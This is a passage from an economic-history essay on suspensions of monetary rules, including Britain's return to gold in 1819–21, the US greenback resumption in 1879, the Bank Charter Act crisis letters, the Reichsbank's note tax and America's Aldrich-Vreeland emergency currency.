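Taxes gave them another reason for confidence. After 1797 the Bank's notes were backed largely by government debt, so their value depended on the government collecting enough tax to repay the Bank. Pitt introduced Britain's first income tax during the war. Antipa and Chamley (2017), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)*, interpret such measures as signals that the government would do what it took to win without ruining its finances.

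Michael Bordo and Eugene White compared British and French war finance in *A Tale of Two Currencies* (1991). Antipa cites their finding that Britain raised less than 5 per cent of its war revenue by creating money. Bordo and Kydland draw on their work for a further test of whether Britain intended to return to gold. A government with no such intention would have used money creation as another tax and spread the burden of both over time. The British government spread its taxes over time but not its money creation, as a government would if it expected to have to bring prices down again.

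*The suspension of the gold standard as sustainable monetary policy* (Newby, 2012) models a government that can maintain convertibility only in peacetime. During war, the plan to return to gold replaces gold as the restraint on the government. Its policy remains credible as long as it plans to resume convertibility, and the public retaliates if it drops the plan. The model shows that keeping such a promise can be in a government's own interest, but not that fear of retaliation moved Parliament in 1819.

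### What gold and bond prices show about belief in the return

The gold premium is the percentage by which the market price of gold exceeds the official price. It is the best continuous record of how people valued the paper pound. Antipa used a statistical method to find the dates when the average premium shifted abruptly, without choosing any events beforehand. She then searched *The Times* and the government's *London Gazette* for news that had just arrived on those dates.

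Most of the shifts coincided with war news. The premium rose after French victories in Spain in 1808 and peaked at 45 per cent in mid-1813. It fell by 60 per cent when peace came in 1814, doubled in March 1815 when Napoleon returned to Paris, and fell by almost 60 per cent after Waterloo. It rose again in late 1817, when the government was issuing more short-term debt and protesters were demanding the vote. It disappeared in May 1819, when Parliament settled the terms of the return to gold.

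Antipa argues that people were estimating the chance of a devaluation. A longer war meant more debt, and a lower parity would make the debt easier to bear. Suppose people thought there was a one in four chance that Britain would return to gold with the official price 40 per cent higher, and otherwise would return at the old parity. Ignoring the delay before the return, a paper pound would be worth about 93 per cent of a gold one, a premium on gold of nearly 8 per cent. If a lost battle raised the chance of devaluation to one in two, the premium would rise to about 17 per cent.

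The doubling in March 1815 is her best evidence against the view that only the quantity of notes mattered, because the government had not yet spent anything on the new campaign. But Britain would also soon need gold for its armies and allies, which would raise the price of gold even if everyone expected a return to the old parity. O'Brien and Palma object for similar reasons to treating the premium as a measure of expected inflation. The fall in May 1819 is easier to interpret because the only change was Parliament's decision, although the premium was small by then.

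Government borrowing costs moved much less. The main British bond was the consol, which paid 3 per cent a year for ever, so its yield rose when its price fell. Chadha and Newby find that yields peaked in May 1798 and were back at their level before the suspension by 1799. For the whole of 1790 to 1850, Antipa calculates these averages:

| | On gold | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3.40% | 4.33% |
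| War | 4.51% | 4.95% |

In wartime, lenders charged about 0.4 percentage points more during the suspension. The peacetime gap is larger, but it compares a few difficult years with a long period of peace that ran to 1850, so the suspension can explain only part of it. Lenders clearly saw some risk, but they did not treat the British government as about to break its word.

### The Act of 1819 and who paid for it

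By 1819 prices were still about 21 per cent higher than in 1797, and the national debt had reached 260 per cent of national income. Returning to gold at the old parity required prices to fall, and a lower parity would have avoided much of that fall. Historians disagree about how close Britain came to choosing a lower parity. Antipa considers devaluation a real possibility. Bordo and Kydland find little discussion of it in the ten years after the Bullion Report, and say the serious opposition came in the last year before resumption.

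The Commons approved the terms without opposition on 26 May 1819. The law became known as Peel's Act, after Robert Peel, who chaired the committee that proposed it. It required the Bank to redeem its notes in gold bars from 1 February 1820 at £4 1s an ounce, 4 per cent above the old official price. The price would fall to £3 19s 6d in October and to the old price on 1 May 1821. Payment in coin would follow by 1 May 1823. The smallest amount the Bank had to pay out was 60 ounces, which cost over £230, so at first only merchants and bankers could exchange notes for gold. This let the Bank test its reserve without a rush of ordinary noteholders.

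Peel's Act also dealt with the dispute that had held up earlier attempts to resume payments in coin. The government had to repay the Bank £10 million of short-term debt, and the Bank could no longer lend to it for more than three months without Parliament's approval. The Bank began paying coin on 1 May 1821, two years earlier than planned.

Falling prices hurt people who owed fixed sums, because they had to repay the same amount from smaller incomes. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers campaigned for a lower parity. Taxpayers also lost, because interest on the national debt stayed the same in pounds while each pound became harder to earn. Bondholders gained. Someone who lent to the government in mid-1813, when the premium was 45 per cent, later received interest in pounds that bought 45 per cent more gold than the pounds they had lent.

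The people who gained also had more say in the decision. Antipa notes that members of Parliament had to own property and that many held government debt. Only about 1.5 per cent of the population could vote, and neither Manchester nor Birmingham had its own member. The promise may have been easier to keep because most of the people who would pay for it had no vote.

The return to gold did not fully restore Britain's old monetary system or people's old habits with money. Within days of the suspension, Parliament had allowed the Bank to issue notes for less than £5, and many people used paper money for the first time. O'Brien and Palma find that Bank notes never fell back to their earlier share of the money supply, and that their importance grew again after 1821.

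### The greenback suspension

In the United States, banks suspended gold payments first, and legislation followed. The banks had lent the Treasury large amounts of gold for the Civil War, and a dispute with Britain made depositors afraid of a second war. New York's banks stopped paying gold on 30 December 1861, and the Treasury soon did the same.

In February 1862, Congress passed the Legal Tender Act, which authorised $150 million in notes, soon known as greenbacks. Later Acts raised the limit to $450 million. Creditors had to accept greenbacks for almost all debts, but importers had to pay customs duties in gold, and the government used this gold to pay the interest on its bonds. It thus kept its promise to bondholders while suspending its promise to people who held its money.

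Congress issued the greenbacks on the understanding that they would become convertible, but, as Bordo and Kydland note, it did not say when or on what terms. The early British Acts had at least named a date or an event that would end the suspension. The greenback also lost far more of its value than the paper pound. In the summer of 1864, when the North's victory was still in doubt, a greenback dollar was worth less than 40 cents in gold.

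| Year | Average price of $100 in gold, in greenbacks |
|---|---|
| 1862 | $113 |
| 1864 | $203 |
| 1865 | $157 |
| 1868 | $140 |
| 1870 | $115 |
| 1874 | $111 |
| 1875 | $115 |
| 1876 | $112 |
| 1877 | $105 |
| 1878 | $101 |

After the Civil War, Congress first tried to return to gold by reducing the number of notes. The Contraction Act of April 1866 allowed the Treasury to withdraw greenbacks gradually. Prices fell, people protested, and Congress repealed the Act in February 1868. For the next seven years, supporters of an early return to gold fought several groups of opponents. Some wanted to keep paper money permanently, some would have accepted gold at a lower parity, and others were willing to return at the old parity once the economy had grown enough to need all the notes in circulation.

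The bonds were also in dispute because the law required interest to be paid in gold but was unclear about the principal, which some politicians wanted to repay in greenbacks. In the Public Credit Act of March 1869, Congress pledged to repay the bonds in gold and to redeem the greenbacks as soon as practicable, again without setting a date. The economist Charles Calomiris thinks this Act and a Supreme Court ruling upholding contracts for payment in gold probably established the belief that the country would return to gold.

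### The Supreme Court changes its mind

In February 1870 the Supreme Court nearly took part of the decision away from Congress. In *Hepburn v. Griswold* it ruled that Congress could not make creditors accept greenbacks for debts incurred before the Legal Tender Act. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had issued the notes as Treasury secretary during the war, wrote the opinion.

President Ulysses Grant nominated two new justices on the day of the *Hepburn* ruling. In May 1871, both joined the five-to-four majority that reversed it in *Knox v. Lee*. If *Hepburn* had stood, many debtors would have needed gold, and Congress would have faced much more pressure to return to gold quickly. After the reversal, Congress could keep paper money as legal tender for as long as it liked.

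The Supreme Court did not settle whether the United States' suspension was lawful until nine years after it began, and the outcome depended on which justices had joined the Court in the meantime. Britain had settled the same question within ten weeks by indemnifying the Bank of England.

### A date, a reserve and a quiet morning

A bank panic in 1873 strengthened the demand for more paper money, and the Treasury put $26 million in retired greenbacks back into circulation. The Republicans lost the House in the 1874 elections, but passed the Resumption Act in January 1875, before the new members took their seats. The Act committed the Treasury to pay gold for greenbacks from 1 January 1879 and let it sell bonds to obtain the gold. It left open whether the Treasury could reissue the notes it redeemed, which helped the party's factions agree on it.

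The next Congress could have repealed the Resumption Act, so the presidential election of 1876 put the resumption date at risk. The Greenback candidate, Peter Cooper, opposed resumption. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, was on the soft-money side, which wanted plentiful paper money, and the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, was on the hard-money side. Hayes won by a single electoral vote after a long dispute over the returns. In late 1877 the House voted to repeal the Act, but the Senate did not.

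Hayes's Treasury secretary, John Sherman, meanwhile sold bonds for gold. By the end of 1878 he had a reserve of about $133 million against some $347 million in greenbacks, or roughly 38 cents per dollar. In May 1878 Congress had forbidden the Treasury to retire any more notes. This satisfied many opponents of resumption, because gold payments would not reduce the amount of paper money.

The gold premium disappeared in mid-December, two weeks before the deadline. New Year's Day was a holiday, so payments began on 2 January 1879. People exchanged $135,000 in notes for gold at the Treasury's New York office that day, while others exchanged $400,000 in gold for notes. Once people were sure they could get gold, most preferred paper, which was easier to carry.

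### What the greenback's price shows

The US government had some bonds outstanding that paid in gold and others that paid in greenbacks, and comparing their yields shows whether lenders expected the greenback to rise or fall against gold. If a gold bond yields 6 per cent and a similar greenback bond yields 5 per cent, buyers of the greenback bond must expect greenbacks to gain about 1 per cent a year against gold. Bordo and Kydland report that Calomiris, like Richard Roll before him, found that greenback bonds yielded less than gold ones. Lenders therefore expected the greenback to rise.

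Calomiris also compared the greenback's expected rise with its actual rise for each half-year from 1869 to 1878. The difference was close to zero in most of them. It was largest in the first half of 1869, when the greenback did better than expected because of the pledge to repay bonds in gold, and in the first half of 1876, when it did worse than expected because of the approaching election. Lenders thus seem to have thought the return to gold was likely, but understood that an election could delay or prevent it.

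Small errors over six months do not show that lenders were confident about 1879. The average price of gold was higher in 1875, just after Congress had set the date, than in 1874. At the 1875 price, a greenback was worth about 87 cents in gold. Anyone certain of full payment in January 1879 could have gained about 4 per cent a year in gold by holding greenbacks, and earned interest as well by lending them. If most people had been certain, they would have bought greenbacks until this gain was much smaller. The law alone only partly persuaded people, and the premium on gold did not fall far until 1877, when Hayes was in office and Sherman was accumulating gold.

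Wholesale prices fell by about half between 1865 and 1879. The stock of greenbacks fell much less, so most of the decline came from the economy growing faster than the money supply. Farmers and other debtors had to sell about twice as much to repay the same number of dollars. Bondholders gained even more than in Britain. Someone who bought a $1,000 bond with greenbacks in July 1864 paid the equivalent of about $390 in gold and could later collect $1,000 in gold from taxpayers.

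### Did they keep a rule or win a political fight?

Both countries kept the rule if the test is whether they returned to gold at the old parity. Whether they returned soon enough is harder to judge. Britain took almost six years after Waterloo, and the United States nearly fourteen after the end of the Civil War. The contingent rule allows some delay after a war, but nobody in 1815 or 1865 could have said how much. Almost any country that eventually returned at the old parity would therefore count as keeping the rule, so these two cases support the theory less than they appear to.

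The theory fits Britain better than the United States. The British argued mainly about the date, and the old parity was written into law and then passed the Commons unopposed. Americans were still disputing both the date and the principle two years before the deadline. Bordo and Kydland acknowledge that much of the American record looks like discretion. They cite the historian Irwin Unger's view that a Tilden victory would have changed only the date. Unger may be right, but the House that voted for repeal in 1877 would have found Tilden much easier to deal with than Hayes, and a delay of several years could have grown longer.

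The promise still mattered despite the politics. It gave supporters of gold a definite position to defend, while their opponents disagreed about what should replace it. It also led many people to lend money, and they stood to lose if the government broke it. Many of these lenders sat in Parliament in Britain. The United States had a much wider electorate, and the result there was much closer.

The wording of the promises also mattered. Tying the return to peace did not work in 1802 or 1814, and the greenback stayed below par for years after the United States promised to resume as soon as practicable. Setting a date was not enough either, since Britain missed five between 1803 and 1819. The two laws that succeeded set a date and supplied the means to meet it. The 1819 law provided for repayment of the Bank's loans, and the 1875 law gave the power to sell bonds for gold. Both laws passed when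 the premium was already far below its peak, so they may have succeeded partly because Parliament and Congress waited until the promise was easier to keep.

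## How did the Bank Charter Act survive three suspensions it did not provide for?

In 1797, the British government suspended the Bank of England's promise to pay gold for its notes, and took 24 years to restore it. In 1847, 1857 and 1866, ministers set aside a narrower rule, the Bank Charter Act's limit on how many notes the Bank could issue. Each time, the Bank kept paying gold for its notes, and the limit stayed in the law unchanged. The Act did not provide for any suspension, and Robert Peel, the Prime Minister who introduced it, had refused to include such a provision.

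### Two departments and a fixed limit

After its return to gold, the Bank could issue as many notes as it liked, provided it paid gold for them on demand. This left it close to running out of gold. Its reserves fell to £1.3 million in 1825 and £2.4 million in 1839, according to figures the banker and MP John Lubbock gave Parliament in 1873 (Hansard). Peel wanted paper money to behave as gold coin would, so that if gold left the country, the quantity of notes would fall by the same amount, whatever the Bank's directors thought.

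The *Bank Charter Act 1844* split the Bank of England into two departments. The Issue Department received £14 million of securities, including the government's debt to the Bank, and all the gold that the rest of the Bank did not need. It could issue notes equal to the total value of both. It could issue more only in exchange for gold or a limited amount of silver. The Banking Department took deposits and made loans like any other bank. It held its own reserve of notes and coin but could not create notes. The Bank had to publish accounts for both departments every week.

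The £14 million limit could rise only if another bank gave up issuing its own notes, and by 1857 it had reached £14,475,000. The Bank's position on 11 November 1857 can be worked out from figures that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Cornewall Lewis, gave the Commons that year, as recorded in Hansard.

| 11 November 1857 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Securities in the Issue Department | £14,475,000 |
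| Gold in the Issue Department | £6,667,000 |
| Notes the law allowed | £21,142,000 |
| Notes held by the public | £20,185,000 |
| Notes left in the Banking Department | £957,000 |
| Coin in the Banking Department | £504,000 |
| Private deposits the Banking Department owed | £12,935,000 |

A banker who withdrew £100,000 in notes and locked them in a safe took no gold from the Bank. But the Banking Department then had £100,000 less to lend or pay out, and it could get more notes from the Issue Department only by handing over gold. The next day the Banking Department's reserve was down to £581,000, while London's bankers alone had £5.5 million on deposit there. The Bank as a whole held gold worth more than a third of the notes in public hands, yet within days it could have been unable to pay its depositors.

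The Act suited a crisis in which gold was leaving the country, but not a domestic panic, in which people hoarded notes. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, point out that the limit on notes could make such a panic worse. Bankers could watch the reserve shrink in the weekly accounts, and anyone who expected the Bank to stop lending had a reason to borrow first. Fear of reaching the limit could therefore help cause the rush that reached it, much like the self-fulfilling devaluations that Obstfeld studied.

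### Why Peel left the exit out

According to The Peel Web's *The 1844 Bank Act*, a set of notes on John Clapham's history of the Bank, the Bank's Governor and Deputy Governor had proposed that three ministers be allowed to approve an issue of notes above the limit in an emergency. When the Commons debated the bill, two members with City connections asked for a similar power. Peel answered, in Hansard, that if ministers had such a power, "a month would not be allowed to elapse" before someone demanded that they use it. Merchants would arrive with sound bills from solvent firms, and the government would find it hard to justify refusing them notes.

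Samuel Jones Loyd, a prominent supporter of the Act, had a further objection to the special clause that London bankers requested. The limit was meant to make money tight when gold began to leave the country, so a clause that offered relief whenever money was tight would remove the limit just when it was needed. Loyd accepted that a crisis might come that no rule could handle, but he thought nobody could define it in advance. He wanted to leave the remedy to the ministers of the day, "subject to their own responsibility, and to the judgment of Parliament". Charles Wood, who was Chancellor in 1847, quoted this passage in the Hansard debate *Commercial Distress* to defend the first suspension.

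Peel seems to have expected the same thing. William Cotton, who was Governor in 1844, told a Commons committee in 1848 that Peel had said he was taking every precaution that legislation prudently could. Peel had added that if a crisis came anyway and someone had to assume "a grave responsibility", men would probably be found willing to do so. Cotton gave this evidence after the first suspension, when supporters of the Act had reason to show they had foreseen it. But Loyd had published his argument in 1844, so the idea predated the suspension.

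Peel's position resembles the exit cost in the earlier worked example. Ministers could still set the rule aside, but they would have to break the law and then ask Parliament to forgive them. The penalty fell on the people who made the decision, as Obstfeld recommends, but critics doubted that it was large enough. The Spectator wrote in October 1847 that the Act was "repealed by anticipation". Once ministers had rescued the City, bankers could expect them to do it again, and the limit might not restrain anyone if it was lifted in every crisis.

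### The three letters

Each time, two ministers wrote to the Governor and Deputy Governor. They recommended that the Bank keep lending, specified a high minimum interest rate, and promised to ask Parliament for an indemnity if the Bank had to exceed the limit. The letter did not legally suspend the Act. As Lubbock pointed out, the Chancellor had no authority to set it aside, so the directors were still responsible if they broke it.

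| | 1847 | 1857 | 1866 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of letter | 25 October | 12 November | 11 May |
| Who asked for it | Leading City firms | Nobody, according to Lewis | Private and joint-stock banks |
| Who signed | Lord John Russell and Charles Wood | Lord Palmerston and George Cornewall Lewis | Earl Russell (the same man) and William Gladstone |
| Minimum rate | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Did the Bank exceed the limit? | No | Yes | No |
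| What Parliament did | Approved the ministers' conduct | Passed an indemnity | Nothing further |

The crisis of 1847 followed the collapse of a railway share boom and heavy losses by firms that had bet on high corn prices. On the morning of 25 October the Bank announced that it would lend at 8 per cent, and government bond prices fell because the rate was so high. *The Spectator* reported that the City understood the measure only when *The Times* printed the ministers' letter late that afternoon. The Bank never needed the extra notes. By 13 November, according to *The Spectator*, the mood was better than at any time since the start of October. The Bank cut its rate on 22 November and, as Hansard records, the government withdrew the letter the next day.

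Lewis later argued that the worst had passed before the 1847 letter, which only sped up the recovery. If so, the case is weaker evidence for the power of such letters than it looks.

Nobody had broken the law, but ministers recalled Parliament early to answer for having invited the Bank to break it. Peel, by then out of office, defended them. In February 1848 the Commons resolved, without calling a vote, that the ministers had been justified.

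The 1857 crisis came from the collapse of trade with the United States. A Liverpool bank failed, then two large Scottish ones, and on 10 November a London bill broker. Bill brokers and discount houses bought bills of exchange, which were merchants' promises to pay in a few months' time, for less than their face value. They funded these purchases largely with loans that banks could call in at once. By the second week of November, hardly anyone except the Bank of England would buy bills.

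Lewis told the Commons that the letter was the government's "spontaneous act" and that neither the Bank nor the City had pressed for it. But Schneider (2022), in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, reports that Overend, Gurney & Company, the largest discount house, had asked Downing Street to suspend the Act. Lewis had good reason to play down such requests, since a suspension to suit one firm would have been hard to defend.

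This was the only time the Bank exceeded the limit. On 12 and 13 November the Issue Department gave the Banking Department £2 million in notes against securities instead of gold. Most of them stayed in the Banking Department's reserve. The excess in public hands peaked at £928,000 on 20 November, less than 5 per cent of the notes in circulation, and was gone by 1 December. According to Lewis, alarm diminished but the demand for loans did not. The bills the Bank had bought in London rose from £7.3 million on 9 November to £12 million on 27 November, and in early December Lewis still could not say that the crisis was over.

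Parliament met on 3 December and passed an indemnity for the Bank. The bill also suspended the limit until 28 days after Parliament's first meeting in 1858, as Hansard records, but the suspension would end early if the Bank cut its rate below 10 per cent. In the Hansard debate on the *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*, one critic complained that this allowed unlimited issues for nearly three months on too little evidence.

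The letters also said that the Bank should not profit from the extra notes. Hansard records that Gladstone, then out of office, asked whether this meant the public got the ordinary profit on issuing notes, about 1 per cent, or the 10 per cent that the Bank was charging borrowers. On £2 million, the first came to about £55 a day and the second to about £550.

### How the Bank avoided using the letter in 1866

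Overend, Gurney & Company failed on the afternoon of 10 May 1866, owing £18.7 million. The next day the Bank lent over £4 million, and its reserve fell from nearly £6 million to about £3 million. That afternoon newspapers wrongly reported that the government had suspended the Act. The panic eased, then returned when people learned that the report was false. Nothing else had changed, so this is perhaps the best evidence that the announcement of a suspension itself calmed people.

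Bankers crowded into Gladstone's office to ask for a letter, but the Bank's Governors told him they saw no need to exceed the limit. Hansard records that Gladstone announced the letter in the Commons that night anyway, and Schneider finds that it ended the nationwide panic almost at once.

The Bank's reserve kept falling, however, and on 31 May the Banking Department had only £415,000 in notes. The Bank stayed within the law by borrowing notes overnight. The economist William Newmarch, who worked at another bank, described it as sending the hat round Lombard Street every night. Just after four o'clock on 15 May, the Bank asked the London and Westminster Bank for any notes it could spare, to be returned in the morning. The London and Westminster sent £140,000, and similar loans continued daily until 6 June.

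Schneider attributes this to the condition on profits. Under the letter, profits from lending above the limit would go to the public after the Bank deducted a fair charge for its risk and trouble. If the Bank stayed below the limit, it kept all its profits. Its profit for the half-year to August was 38 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it raised its dividend.

The condition therefore put a cost on leaving the rule, but also gave the Bank a reason to keep notes scarce after the government had allowed it to issue more. The Bank kept its rate at 10 per cent for 95 days, compared with about four weeks at the 8 per cent minimum in 1847. It was probably acting partly out of prudence, since the Banking Department's notes recovered to £4.3 million in late June but fell back to £2.5 million by 19 July. The terms of the letter may also have contributed. Hansard records that in June an MP asked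 whether the permission would lapse if the rate fell below 10 per cent.

### What the lending ledgers show

The letters were supposed to keep credit flowing, and the Bank's daily ledgers show where it went. Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2017) transcribed about 15,000 ledger entries for *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*. The entries cover all of 1847 and four months around each of the later crises, and list who asked for money, how much the Bank lent or refused, and at what rate.

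The Bank lent more in all three crises, but the top fifth of borrowers typically received over three-quarters of the money. In 1857 and 1866 it usually charged more than the market rate. In 1847 it kept its rate below the market's and rationed loans by rejecting a growing share of applications. Few of the loans went bad. Profits and dividends rose after the crises, and Huang and Thomas find no evidence that the Bank passed any of these profits to the government. This suggests that the profit condition went unenforced in 1857, when the Bank did exceed the limit.

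The ledgers cover only London. The branches did about 40 per cent of this business by value in 1847 and 1857 and half of it in 1866, but their records are lost. The missing branch records may partly explain the concentration among large borrowers, because most big discount houses were in London.

### Lowe's attempt to make the exit legal

By 1873 many MPs thought it absurd to keep a law that everyone expected ministers to break. William Fowler, a Liberal MP, wanted relief to come "by and not against law". Robert Crawford, who spoke for the Bank in the Commons, agreed, and said Parliament could trust ministers with a legal power to grant relief because they had shown that they did not give in too readily. Lubbock was reluctant because he feared such a power would lead to extra issues of notes without sufficient reason.

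Robert Lowe, the Chancellor, introduced a bill in June. According to The Spectator, the bill allowed extra notes if the Prime Minister, the Chancellor, the Governor and the Deputy Governor all agreed that three conditions held. The interest rate had to be 12 per cent, there had to be a panic, and the foreign exchanges had to favour Britain, so that gold was not draining abroad. The profits from the extra notes would go to the state.

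These conditions might have worked badly in the earlier crises. The Bank's rate was no higher than 10 per cent when ministers wrote each of the three letters, so the Bank would first have had to raise it further. In 1866 gold was already leaving the country, so the second condition would probably not have been met. The Governors also thought an excess issue of notes was unnecessary that year, and under Lowe's bill either of them could have blocked the measure that calmed the panic.

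The Spectator's *The New Bank Act* raised a different problem, after rumours that a fixed interest rate alone would trigger the extra issue. The Bank could lend out its reserve at low rates, then raise its rate to the trigger and keep lending with new notes. It might even gain by causing a panic. *The Spectator* preferred to give the Treasury a legal power with no fixed conditions, so that ministers remained answerable to Parliament. Lowe's bill did not settle the question, because Gladstone, now Prime Minister, saw no prospect of finding time for it and the government withdrew it on 7 July. Some other countries did enact escape clauses in advance.

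### Breaking the law and answering for it

Peel's approach kept suspensions rare. Ministers wrote three suspension letters in the Act's first 22 years, whereas Peel had predicted that people would demand suspension within a month if ministers had a legal power to grant it. Crawford argued that ministers' restraint justified giving them that power, but they had shown this restraint when each suspension meant inviting a breach of the law. They might have been less careful if they had only needed to sign an order.

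The lack of a suspension clause also helped the Bank to hold more gold. Lubbock said that its gold stock had never fallen below £6 million since the Act. The directors might have learned to keep more anyway, but the Governor told the 1858 committee that without the law, outside pressure could have warped their judgment. If the Act had included a standing permission to suspend, merchants could have pressed whoever held that power to use it.

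The Act probably survived mainly because the suspensions did not touch the promise to pay gold. Lewis stressed that in 1857 gold was no longer draining abroad and that anyone could still exchange the new notes for it. Noteholders had little reason to fear a loss, and the government could restore the limit on notes without the falling prices that made the returns to gold in 1821 and 1879 painful. A government that had invited the Bank to stop paying gold would have found it much harder to get forgiveness.

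The arrangement had drawbacks. Nobody could be sure that the letter would come in time, and a House of Lords committee found that the Act had made the panic of 1847 materially worse. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, wanted the Bank to commit openly to lending in a crisis. *The Spectator* thought some uncertainty was useful, because lenders turned away the most reckless borrowers first when credit was tight. Both views may be right, since doubt about whether help will come can restrain speculators in a boom and also frighten sound merchants in a panic.

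Parliament also scrutinised the suspensions less over time, which weakened the restraint on ministers of having to answer for them afterwards. It held inquiries after 1847 and 1857, but in 1866 the MP Edward Watkin asked three times for a royal commission and never got one. The Bank had stayed within the limit, so it needed no indemnity, and it never had to explain to an inquiry why it had kept its rate at 10 per cent for so long.

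The critics were right that people came to expect a rescue. Huang and Thomas think this expectation was probably enough to calm the crises of 1878 and 1890, when there was little pressure on the Bank's reserve of notes. By then the unwritten option of suspending the Act had much of the effect of a standing permission, and ministers did not have to use it.

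## What happened when the exit was written into the rule in advance?

When German lawmakers wrote a new banking law in 1875, Britain had already suspended its Bank Charter Act three times. The German lawmakers concluded that Britain's fixed limit on notes had helped to cause panics, so they let their own central bank, the Reichsbank, exceed its limit at any time if it paid a tax. The United States and Britain later wrote exits into their own rules, with taxes, deadlines or both.

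### The Reichsbank's 5 per cent tax

The law let the Reichsbank issue notes equal to its cash plus 250 million marks. Cash meant German coin, gold, government paper money and the notes of other German banks. On any notes above the limit, the bank paid the imperial treasury a tax of 5 per cent a year. Nobody had to declare an emergency or give permission. A separate rule, which had no exit, required metal and government paper to cover at least a third of the notes.

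A bank that pays 5 per cent on its extra notes loses money if it lends them at 4 per cent. The drafters therefore expected the Reichsbank to raise its interest rate to at least 5 per cent whenever it went over the limit. More expensive loans would discourage borrowers, and the extra notes would return to the bank. The bank's own history, published in English as the National Monetary Commission's *The Reichsbank 1876-1900* (1910), records how often it used the exit.

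| Years | Times over the limit | Largest excess, million marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1876–80 | 0 | None |
| 1881–85 | 5 | 32.7 |
| 1886–90 | 10 | 109.5 |
| 1891–95 | 4 | 148.3 |
| 1896–1900 | 71 | 371.2 |

The German economy had outgrown the limit. Exports rose by 78 per cent between 1875 and 1900, and businesses needed far more cash at the end of each quarter, when many payments fell due. The limit had risen as smaller banks gave up their right to issue notes, but only to 293.4 million marks. The Reichsbank was over the limit throughout the last three months of 1899.

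The tax did not work as its drafters intended. The Reichsbank often kept its rate below 5 per cent while it was over the limit, and paid the difference out of its profits. The tax peaked in September 1899 at about 1.5 million marks a month. The bank's history defends this practice on the ground that the limit was a poor measure of danger. In 1875 the government had expected the bank to exceed the limit only when metal covered no more than about 55 per cent of the notes. By the late 1890s the bank often exceeded it when metal covered more than 70 per cent.

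The Reichsbank's managers also had little to lose from the tax, because they were imperial officials who could not own shares in the bank. The Empire received the tax but also took a share of the bank's profits, so part of the tax was money it would have received anyway. The tax therefore did not meet Obstfeld's condition that a useful penalty should fall on the person who decides. Germany's private note-issuing banks paid the same tax out of their shareholders' money, and they mostly stayed within their limits.

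The Reichsbank came back under the limit each time it went over. But in 1899 the Reichstag, the German parliament, raised the limit by about half, to 450 million marks, starting in 1901. The government had asked for only 400 million because it wanted to keep the tax as a warning to business. A law of 1909 raised the limit again, to 550 million marks, or 750 million at the end of each quarter. Westerfield's textbook chapter *Bank Notes In Germany* also attributes the higher limit to the frequent use of the exit.

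These increases probably did little harm. Even at the worst point in 1899, metal and government paper covered just over half of the notes, and the bank kept paying gold for them. Taxing extra notes had suited busy quarter-ends, but in August 1914 the German government wanted to pay for the First World War with new money, so it abolished the tax and suspended convertibility. It also let the Reichsbank count notes from state-backed loan offices as cash, which made the one-third rule easy to meet and, according to Westerfield, promoted inflation.

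### America's emergency currency

National banks in the United States, the commercial banks with a federal charter, could issue notes only against federal government bonds. In the panic of 1907 they could not create enough notes to meet withdrawals, and many stopped paying out deposits in cash. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908 gave them an exit from this rule by letting them issue notes against other assets once the Treasury Secretary allowed it. These assets included commercial paper (short-term business debt) and warehouse receipts for stored goods (Fulmer 2022). Notes issued this way carried a tax that started at 5 per cent a year and rose by one percentage point a month to 10 per cent. The Act was due to expire on 30 June 1914.

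Many people doubted that it would work. The economist J. Laurence Laughlin called it "a Pandora's box of unknown possibilities for evil", as the Richmond Fed recounts. William Ridgely, who supervised national banks, had warned that only a desperate bank would dare to apply for such notes, because applying would mean admitting weakness, and no bank applied for six years.

The Treasury once tested the idea. In June 1913, when businesses were worried about tariff cuts, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo announced that he would issue emergency currency to any bank that qualified. No bank applied, but Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, finds that railway shares rose by more than 2.5 per cent the day after the announcement, their largest daily gain in that half-year. One day's prices cannot prove much, but they fit what happened in London in 1866, when a false report of a suspension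 calmed the panic for a few hours.

The emergency came in the summer of 1914, when Europeans began selling American securities and taking the proceeds home in gold. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July. On 4 August Congress amended the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, raising the ceiling on emergency notes from $500 million to $1 billion. It also cut the tax on the notes to 3 per cent a year for the first three months, after which the rate rose by half a point a month to 6 per cent. Keeping $1 million of emergency notes in circulation for six months now cost a bank $17,500 in tax, compared with $37,500 under the original schedule.

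Congress also changed the Federal Reserve Act to let the Treasury Secretary lift other restrictions on who could issue the notes. Without this change, many large New York banks would not have qualified, according to *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914* (Jacobson and Tallman, 2013). The exit Congress had designed six years earlier was therefore too narrow for the emergency, and it worked only because Congress could widen it within days. It was also lucky that the exit still existed, because it would have expired five weeks before the crisis if Congress had not extended it by a year while the new Federal Reserve was being set up.

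Lofthus's *Protocols for Handling the Issuance and Redemption of Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency* records that banks issued $386 million of emergency notes between August 1914 and February 1915. About 1,360 of the country's 7,578 national banks took part. They began returning notes in large amounts in late October, shortly before the first tax payment was due, and some sent back notes they had never put into circulation. By 1 July 1915 only about $172,000 remained, all from one failed bank in Pennsylvania. The *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, a business newspaper, had favored keeping the Act for another year or two, or even indefinitely, but Congress let it expire because the Federal Reserve had opened and could create currency itself.

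Silber points out that the money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 per cent in the three months after July 1914, whereas it shrank at 11.6 per cent in the last three months of 1907. The emergency notes were only one difference between the two crises. The stock exchange stayed closed for more than four months, which made it harder for foreigners to take gold out. Jacobson and Tallman add that New York's banks also lent to one another through clearing-house certificates, a private substitute for cash in payments between banks. Trust companies and state banks relied on the certificates because most of them could not get emergency currency.

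Lofthus credits the tax with bringing the notes back so quickly. It probably helped, since each bank paid it out of its own profits and it rose every month after the third. But the need for the notes was disappearing at the same time. Gold exports had stopped by mid-November, so the episode does not show what banks would have done if the crisis had lasted for years.

### The Federal Reserve's thirty days

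The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 required the regional reserve banks to hold gold worth at least 40 per cent of their notes, and other reserves against deposits. It also allowed the Federal Reserve Board in Washington to suspend these requirements for up to 30 days and then renew the suspension for up to 15 days at a time. The Act did not limit the number of renewals.

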